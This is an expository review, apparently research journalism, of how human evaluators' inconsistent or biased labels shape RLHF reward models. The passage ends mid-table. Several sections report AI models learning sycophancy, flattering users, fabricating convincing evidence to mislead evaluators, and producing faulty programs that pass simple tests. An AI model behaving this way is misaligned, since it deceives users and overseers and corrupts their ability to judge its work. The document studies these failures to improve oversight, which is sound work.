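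Non-attitudes make up 57% of the table, but the researchers selected these cases because the scores differed by 15 points or more. Of all 683 similar pairs, the 25 non-attitudes are less than 4%. The true share could be higher, since someone who moved the slider at random would land within 15 points of her earlier score more than a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

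The pattern in the table also partly reflects how the researchers classified cases. They called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it, so greetings were always likely to end up in that column. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same to an observer.

PRISM's design suggests some more ordinary explanations. Each conversation opened with up to four replies from different models on one screen, so a plain greeting might have looked perfect beside a broken reply and dull beside a friendlier one. After that, participants scored two replies from a single model side by side, which could easily be identical if they were short. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had exactly the same prompt, although the search allowed near matches. People seldom type the same long sentence twice, so they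 probably scored some of these pairs on a single screen. Those pairs can't show a preference changing over time, and may only show that participants felt they should give the two sliders different scores.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%, and seems to come from a wider pool of about 44,000 pairs, 54.9% of which were inconsistent. Four replies to one opening message make six pairs, and PRISM has 8,011 conversations, so different replies to the same message could make up most of that pool. If they did, many of the gaps in score would only mean that people rated good replies higher than bad ones.

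### The same request in different words

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. In four of those pairs, the researchers expected the two prompts to get different scores. In one pair, the first prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the second asked about teenagers. A person could score those two differently without contradicting herself.

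The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged that both versions made the same request. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

| Subject of the pair | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
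| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One reactor prompt asked for steps to override the boron controls while "ignoring alarms". The other asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. One person scored the first 100 and the second 0. The average also fell by 15 points, so the wording pushed people in a common direction, as framing does. (They may have seen a real difference, though, since maximising power sounds more like a plant's ordinary business.)

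In the app pair, more than a fifth of people changed their scores by over 30 points, but the average barely changed. Ghafouri and colleagues count these shifts as constructed preferences too, but shifts that cancel out look more like random error. Telling the two apart requires measuring how much people's scores vary when the wording stays the same, and nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice. The team's own follow-up survey had just 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, only one of which showed a statistically significant shift.

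On the four pairs that should have received different scores, 7.9% of responses scored the worse prompt more than 15 points below the other. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers regard such responses as non-attitudes, because no sensible view of harm would produce them. They admit that the person may have been confused about the scale, and that a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse.

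### Whether consistent raters are better judges

People who rate inconsistently would matter more to a developer if they changed the overall verdict. To test whether they do, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much that person's scores varied across random sets. The ratio of the first to the second was below 1 on average, meaning that most people's scores followed some pattern.

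The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The team then simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. According to the paper, leaving out the inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. These add up to 28, or roughly 18.6% of the 150 prompts, so the reported figure may combine both comparisons. If so, leaving out the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11%.

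"Inconsistent" has a different meaning here than it did for the greeting, because the scores are for different prompts. A theme might contain both a question about the warning signs of self-harm and a request for methods. If one rater scores them 10 and 95, the wide spread counts against her, while a colleague who gives both 90 looks consistent but is arguably the worse judge. A filter of this kind could favour people who treat everything on a sensitive subject as dangerous.

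The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but without correct answers it could not establish which verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Developers also could not easily screen raters for consistency in advance, because demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted it.

### Inattention and better noise models

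Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items, and because they vary with wording and type of content. This is more convincing for the question about Kanye West than for the greeting. Someone who passed a few checks may not have read every reply, and even a conscientious person might stop bothering with small talk. Greetings are also about as unambiguous as items get, yet people were inconsistent on them. Paying such a person more might make their scores for "Hi there!" steadier, but it wouldn't give them a preference about it.

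Ghafouri and colleagues accept that existing statistical models, such as versions of the Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for each evaluator and each item, could accommodate the inconsistencies. But they argue that different causes need different treatment. A developer should drop or discount non-attitudes, ask a better question where preferences are constructed, fix the task where people misunderstood it, and train on the genuine preferences. They add that standard noise models handle errors poorly when they are biased in one direction, as the inconsistent raters' errors were towards lower harm scores.

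That last point is weak, because a model can easily include a separate level of strictness for each rater, and strictness that applies equally to two replies cancels out when a rater chooses between them. The point about causes is stronger, because if an evaluator picks each of two replies half the time, her labels alone can't show whether she has no view or sees a good case for both. Somebody has to ask her, or reword the question and check whether her choices change.

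The ICML conference lists the same paper under a milder title, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. In the abstract there, Ghafouri and colleagues say only that the assumption of genuine preferences "warrants systematic examination". Their evidence supports this weaker claim better than the claim that annotations often fail to reflect preferences.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

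*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far evaluators' stated reasons can be trusted as evidence that a preference lies behind a label. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data. After half of the choices, participants saw one reply on a new page, were told they had chosen it as the better one, and were asked why. In four of the 20 trials, the reply had secretly been swapped for the one they had rejected. Psychologists had earlier done much the same with photographs of faces, and named the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

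The participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. The other 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen a reply about how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page instead showed her a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and she praised its "specific and accurate information".

Wu used language models to sort the explanations by content, with some manual checking.

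| What the explanation drew on | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The rejected reply on the page | 21.0% |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Nothing specific, as in "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| The participant pointed out the swap | 9.0% |

In about a fifth of cases, people gave reasons for liking a reply they had turned down moments before. Developers therefore can't assume that a fluent explanation describes what led to the choice. This makes written reasons less useful for finding gaps in guidelines, since some may be invented. But more than a third of the explanations matched the reply the person had actually picked, so many people remembered something about it even without noticing the swap.

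None of this shows that the original labels were wrong. Participants chose before the swap, with both replies in view, and the swap didn't alter their choices. (Wu separately trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that experiment didn't involve these participants.) To notice a swap, they had to recognise text with nothing beside it for comparison. Someone can have a good reason for picking a reply and still not recognise its wording a moment later, particularly after reading a dozen similar pairs. A participant may also notice the swap and keep quiet, thinking that she must have clicked on the wrong reply. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

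Participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs. This might be because few of them had firm preferences, but it could equally be because even attentive people often disagree about close pairs. Showing people the same two replies later and asking them to choose again would test more directly whether their preferences were firm, but Wu leaves this to future work.

### Which judgements are most exposed

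Trivial exchanges probably produce the most arbitrary ratings, but they also matter least. An evaluator who has to choose between two equally good greetings will pick more or less arbitrarily, and the result is mostly random error. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving such items out of preference data, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

Moral and political questions are more worrying, because people can often see reasons on both sides and the wording may determine which reasons come to mind. PRISM's participants also disagreed about how much a model's values matter. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked them to rate the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while reflecting the user's values averaged 54, with widely spread answers.

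Some evaluators have more settled views on a moral question than others. Someone who has argued about abortion for 20 years will presumably judge a reply on the subject much the same way next month, while someone considering a question for the first time may not. Similarly, Converse found in 1964 that people who had brought up an issue without prompting gave much more stable answers to questions about it.

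Ratings are most reliable when answers clearly differ in quality, as Ghafouri and colleagues agree. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were more likely to repeat a choice after three days if their first preference had been strong. Even when the difference is clear, the form of the question may affect the rating. The person who gave the geocaching explanation scores of 89 and 15 was rating a correct answer on a slider. If she had instead compared it with an incorrect one, she would probably have picked it both times.

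## How evaluator error reaches the trained model

An evaluator's error can shrink or grow at two stages of training, first when a reward model learns from the labels and then when a language model trains against that reward model. Random errors tend to shrink, but errors that many labels share can become much larger.

### Random errors in the reward model

Wu, who tested whether people notice when someone swaps the reply they chose, also measured how much label error a reward model can tolerate. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dataset and reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) as reward models on the altered data, then tested both on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

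Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average margin by which DeBERTa scored chosen replies above rejected ones. Halving Gemma's margin required reversing 32.6%. Accuracy, meaning how often the chosen reply scores higher, fell only slightly at first. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With half the labels reversed, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing.

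Accuracy doesn't reflect much of the damage because it counts only which reply scored higher, not by how much. Reversing 10% of labels has the same effect as choosing 20% of them by coin toss, since half the tosses would give the right label. A true lead of 1 point then looks like 0.78 points, as in the earlier example of the inattentive evaluator, but the better reply still ranks first.

Changes in ranking can also cancel out in the overall accuracy. When trained with 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Most of these were presumably close pairs that neither model could rank reliably, and some would probably change between any two training runs.

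The changed rankings matter more than the halved lead. If every score shrinks by half, a developer can get the same trained model by halving the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, but adjusting that penalty can't correct a wrong ranking.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reported more reassuring results in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained four kinds of reward model on each of four datasets. With 30% of the labels reversed, 14 of the 16 combinations kept at least 88% of their best accuracy. The worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, kept 79%. If its best accuracy was 70%, it would have fallen to about 55%, not much better than guessing. Given these losses, the paper's claim that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of labels were wrong is too strong.

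The two studies have mostly consistent findings but use different measures. Shen and colleagues found that as noise increases, the predicted probabilities move closer to 50% without crossing it, which is the same effect as Wu's shrinking lead. Noise shrinks the lead, Wu's main measure, but preserves the order of the replies, which Shen and colleagues used to judge the models. Noise had one benefit on the UltraFeedback dataset, where reversing 30% of labels cut the average gap between a reward model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the original model had been overconfident.

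### Errors that follow a pattern

Randomly flipped labels are a poor model of evaluators' actual mistakes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a wrong label as depending on the content and on how the two replies compare. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement.

That paper estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noise, while Wu estimates 10–15%. If 39% were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the test labels, but Wu's DeBERTa model matched about 67%. So either the 39% estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

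A small example shows why the pattern of errors matters. Suppose that in 10% of pairs, one reply is flattering but factually wrong and the other is blunt but correct. Evaluators pick the flattering reply in 80% of these pairs and label everything else correctly. Only 8% of all labels are wrong, fewer than in Wu's mildest test. But a reward model trained on these labels scores the flattering replies about 1.4 points higher than the correct ones. If the same number of errors were spread randomly across all pairs, the correct replies would still score higher.

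Wu tested one kind of pattern by reversing the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs made DeBERTa rank 40% of test pairs differently, nearly as many as when the labels carried no information (44%). Reversing them on the pairs furthest apart changed the ranking of only 23%.

This is surprising, since a wrong label on a clear pair seems the worse mistake. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This holds when the labels are correct, because training adjusts the model little on a pair it already ranks confidently. But a wrong label on a clear pair should produce the largest adjustment, so Wu's explanation seems incomplete.

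The result is worrying because evaluators are most likely to err on close calls. However, an evaluator who can't decide will still pick the better reply about half the time, whereas Wu reversed all of these labels. The test therefore resembles a bias that evaluators share more than honest uncertainty. It also assumes that the original labels were right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reversed the 20% of labels with the lowest estimated preference strength, treating them as incorrect, and its reward model improved.

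Random labelling errors can also produce a systematic error in the reward model. In Wu's main experiment, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. With half reversed, the labels favoured neither long nor short replies, but longer replies still tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. That preference presumably came from how the underlying model responds to long text. Careless labelling could therefore produce a reward model that favours length even if no evaluator does.

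### Features that reward models overvalue

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features: length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 replies to exaggerate it, then rewrote the results without the exaggeration, so that both versions had gone through similar editing. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of 80,000 preferences, disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

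The researchers also checked whether the labels on 2,500 of the training pairs had favoured these features. The table gives the results for three of the features. The first column of figures covers training pairs whose replies differed on the feature, and the other two cover the rewritten pairs.

| Feature | Favoured by training labels | Favoured by reward models | Favoured by people |
|---|---|---|---|
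| Longer reply | 46.4% | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| List format | 65.5% | 89.5% | About the same as reward models |
| More jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training magnifies slight imbalances in the labels. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. For length alone, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67.

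The imbalances in the labels explain only part of this. Jargon fits that explanation best. It may accompany real expertise in ordinary replies, so the labels slightly favour it, and a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself. But people who saw the same content with and without jargon clearly preferred it without. Lists also fit the idea of magnification, but people liked them just as much in the rewritten pairs, so rewarding lists hardly departed from human judgement.

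Errors in the labels don't readily explain a preference for length, because the labels favoured the longer reply slightly less than half the time. They explain a preference for vagueness even less well. When only one reply in a training pair was vague, the labels favoured the other more than 95% of the time, yet the reward models chose the reply rewritten to be vaguer about 61% of the time. The rewriting may have changed more than vagueness, since the vague reply in the paper's example is also a bulleted list, which reward models favour. The study is therefore good evidence that reward models differ from human judgement, but weaker evidence that errors in the labels are the reason.

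To stop reward models overvaluing a feature, the team took training pairs in which neither reply had it, rewrote the rejected reply to include it, and kept the original label. Further training on these pairs cut the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and had almost no effect on a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The models had not overvalued those last two features to begin with, so the extra training made them undervalue both.

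### What optimization adds

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Wu used this method to test whether damaged reward models choose worse replies. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 replies, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected replies as the "gold standard".

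Selection guided by the original labels raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were reversed, and with half reversed it was about zero, no better than picking a reply at random. Every reward model's own scores still kept rising as N grew, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of any 32 of them, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress in every case.

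The gold standard was a reward model trained on the same data, including any mistakes Anthropic's workers had made, so it measures how far the damaged models depart from the original labels, not how good the replies are. Best-of-N selection is also milder than reinforcement learning, which changes the language model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically what reinforcement learning does with a biased reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, where every agreeing reply scores Δ points more than every correction, training changes the probability $p$ of agreeing as follows:

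$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} = \frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

β (beta) is the strength of optimization, which increases as the developer weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training and Δ is 1, it will agree 40% of the time at β = 1 and 83% of the time at β = 3. If corrections instead score 1 point higher, agreement falls to 8% at β = 1. Training amplifies whichever preference is in the reward but doesn't create one. It also has little effect on a model that almost never agreed with false beliefs before training.

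Evaluators can favour agreement in most pairs without the reward favouring it on average. Suppose the agreeing reply gets 55% of the votes against a correction in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth. In Bradley-Terry scores, it leads by about 0.2 points in each of the nine pairs and trails by 2.9 in the tenth, so on average the reward slightly favours correction. How often evaluators prefer flattery is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn.

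Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, then generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the guess and 64 that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection became more likely to choose a sycophantic reply on those questions and less likely to on the rest. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

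These tests examine how the reward affects behaviour. The evidence that evaluators' labels affect the reward is mathematical and assumes unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because a correction then contradicts the evaluator. Anthropic's crowd workers and Arena's visitors both judge replies to their own prompts, but nobody has tested the idea by giving the same replies to independent evaluators.

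### Models that learn to persuade their evaluators

If evaluators reward answers that look right, training may improve the answers' appearance more than their accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested this on reading comprehension and programming. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program, and earned more for judging correctly. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although accuracy barely improved. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs.

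| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators tried as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. But the models' invented evidence had become more convincing, and their arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, chosen to imitate how people check code.

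A later reanalysis casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The language model was given so little of it that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. It could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, so the language model could learn little except how to sound convincing.

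The three researchers repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, a newer language model, full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain with the other reading reward or rerun the programming experiment. They did find that the original study had truncated about a third of the programming prompts.

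The original finding still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the information it needs. The faulty set-up is arguably a fair model of training on a task that evaluators can't check. An evaluator with three minutes to read a 5,000-word report may be little better at judging its accuracy than a reward model that wasn't given the source.

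*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models to change a listener's beliefs and rewarded only the size of the change, not correctness. In one test with stubborn listeners, a model made about one invented claim per game at the start of training and more than six after 100 steps. No evaluator made a mistake here, because persuasion was the stated goal. The experiment shows how quickly models can learn to fabricate when only the listener's reaction counts. Human feedback gets closer to this case as evaluators become less able to check what the model says.

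### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

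The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller explanation on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift.

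By OpenAI's account, the ratings contributed but weren't the sole cause. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings. The users who gave a thumbs-up may not have been mistaken, since someone who enjoys a compliment can honestly say so. The error was treating the rating as a measure of how good the reply was for the user.

An experiment at Meta gives better evidence of how such ratings can affect a trained model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's assistant would give a reply a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million real user prompts.

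| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant trained on these hearts learned to say goodbye almost four times as often, sometimes on every turn and to people who weren't leaving. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

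The reward model predicted users' ratings well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which users actually gave hearts. But the ratings partly reflected when people give hearts rather than which replies helped them. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so the experiment can't establish what caused OpenAI's problem. It does show that adding a modest amount of user feedback to other rewards can change a model's personality and make it less helpful by another measure.

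OpenAI could have stopped the release after some of its expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but it went ahead because its other tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and trials.

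Comparing rewards from different sources can expose this kind of problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for social chat. A reward model trained on users' conversations predicted that the twelfth version's replies would beat its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which would normally indicate a great improvement. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, predicted a win rate of 43.7%. With real users, the new version barely changed the number of people engaging and reduced the amount they engaged by 2.9%. The new version had also begun to overuse emoji. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning.

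## Correcting for biased evaluators

A developer that finds its evaluators reward flattery or length can try to estimate the bias and remove it from their labels. It can also change the question it asks evaluators so that the bias matters less, or get the judgements from another source, such as an AI system. Each approach needs a source of judgement that the developer trusts more than its existing labels.

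### Inferring values from biased choices

A smoker who wants to quit may still smoke every day, and a program that treats people's mistakes as random would conclude that she values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) avoids this error by modelling mathematically how particular weaknesses change behaviour. Its program then looks for the combination of values, beliefs and weaknesses that best explains what a person did.

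One weakness was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses most of its appeal over a short delay and much less over each further delay. Suppose a reward $d$ days away feels worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Then $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23 and $110 in 31 days like $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

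In the paper's main example, a woman walks towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the shop. Her route makes sense if she prefers the café but can't resist doughnuts at close range. In another example, someone chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, and the program still gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. When the program didn't account for hyperbolic discounting, it inferred that they preferred doughnuts. After seeing evidence that the woman liked the café, people who judged her route also thought temptation was the most plausible explanation.

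The program can only find weaknesses that somebody has described to it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried to learn such weaknesses from people's behaviour. Their method could start by treating a person as rational apart from random error, then adapt to fit their systematic mistakes.

### Why choices alone can't reveal a bias

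Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some starting assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an evaluator compares a short reply with a longer one that makes the same points, and picks the longer one 73% of the time, which puts its Bradley-Terry score 1 point higher. At least two explanations fit these choices.

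| Explanation | What she values | Effect of bias | Longer reply's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes detail | Longer reply is better by 1 point | None | 1 point |
| She likes brevity but mistakes length for thoroughness | Shorter reply is better by 1 point | Adds 2 points to the longer reply | 1 point |

Both explanations predict the same choices, so even a million more labels wouldn't show whether she likes detail or brevity. We therefore couldn't tell whether she would want a model that writes more or less.

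Watching an evaluator in other situations isn't enough to tell her values from her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour fits any set of values, given a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. She might want nothing and act purely from habit, want exactly what she does and be perfectly rational, or want the opposite and fail every time.

These explanations sound absurd, but the usual way to rule out absurd explanations, which is to prefer simple ones, doesn't exclude them if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Each is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic explanation also has to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. Reversing the realistic explanation, so that the evaluator has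 the opposite values and the opposite biases, adds almost nothing to its length.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but they don't prove it, and the lengths depend on the programming language.

A developer can get around this problem by making a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a mistake. No amount of observed behaviour could supply it. Evans and colleagues assumed that people err through false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random error. For the evaluator in the table, a developer might assume that her choices reflect her values once somebody has pointed out the padding. Under that assumption, her bias was worth 2 points if she then picks the shorter reply 73% of the time, and she had no bias if she still picks the longer one 73% of the time.

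Defining a cognitive bias as a departure from what someone would endorse on reflection already relies on this assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but reflection doesn't always give a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as question order.

Knowing how someone reached a decision would also help. In the paper's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out that her cards will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. We could tell which by reading her reasoning, if we understood what each part of it meant. The nearest equivalent for an evaluator is a written explanation, but Wu found that people often justify choices they didn't make.

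### Reducing the weight of suspect labels

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gets its judgement of what counts as a mistake from a language model. The method adds a number β, called the rationality parameter, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_A - r_B)}}$$

At β = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and at β = 0 the choice is a coin toss from which the reward model learns nothing. Developers normally use the same β for every label. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead has a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and sets

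$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here θ is the probability of bias around which a label loses most of its weight, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight drops. In the larger of the paper's two tests, θ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so a label with a 30% chance of bias had a β of 0.95, while one with a 50% chance had a β of 0.05.

The paper illustrates this kind of bias with a famous problem about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

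The tests used simulated evaluators rather than people. The researchers took multiple-choice questions designed to provoke such errors and had the simulated evaluators pick the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the language model chose the correct answer.

| Training | Larger test (29 kinds of bias) | Smaller test (8 kinds of bias) |
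|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Same β for every label | About 2% | About 10% |
| β adjusted for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The smaller test had only 21 questions, but the larger one had 2,900.

A reward model can learn the right answer even when three quarters of the labels are wrong, if the language model assigns the wrong labels a much lower β than the correct ones. With β = 1 for every label, the biased answer would lead by 1.1 points. But if the three biased labels each have a β of 0.05 and the correct one has a β of 0.95, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6 points.

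The method therefore works about as well as its detector. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the detector recognised most reliably, and by at most 1 point for the four on which it did little better than guess. In the larger test, the team also used 20 annotated examples of each kind of bias to reverse the detector's scores wherever it was consistently wrong, and chose θ and $k$ by checking against correct answers. Choosing θ and $k$ this way would be hard for tone or layout, where there may be no correct answer.

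Changing the weights can't fix a bias that all the evaluators share, either. If they had all picked the biased answer, there would have been no correct label to give more weight to.

The design assesses the evaluator's choice as well as whether the question is likely to provoke a bias, which seems worth keeping whichever detector is used. When the team adjusted β by the question alone, accuracy on the smaller test was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. A correct answer to the Linda problem is an especially useful label, and a method that distrusts every answer to that problem throws it away.

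### Asking a different question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make evaluators' choices fit the formula instead of changing the formula to fit the evaluators. The evaluators compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers taught the evaluators these values first, and so knew what they were supposed to want.

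Even with agreed values, evaluators can compare clips in more than one way. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. In clip A it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, scoring −1. In clip B it makes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. Clip A is better if evaluators compare the points scored. But if the vehicle then drives straight to the goal, it will finish with 40 points after clip A and 44 after clip B, so clip B shows better decisions.

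RLHF algorithms usually assume that people judge a clip by the points scored in it. If people instead judge the decisions made in the clip, these algorithms may learn the wrong values.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards one of the two rules in three ways. They displayed each clip's score under the rule, taught people to calculate and apply that score, or changed only the wording of the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The table shows how often people's choices matched each rule with and without the intervention.

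| Intervention | Points scored | Quality of decisions |
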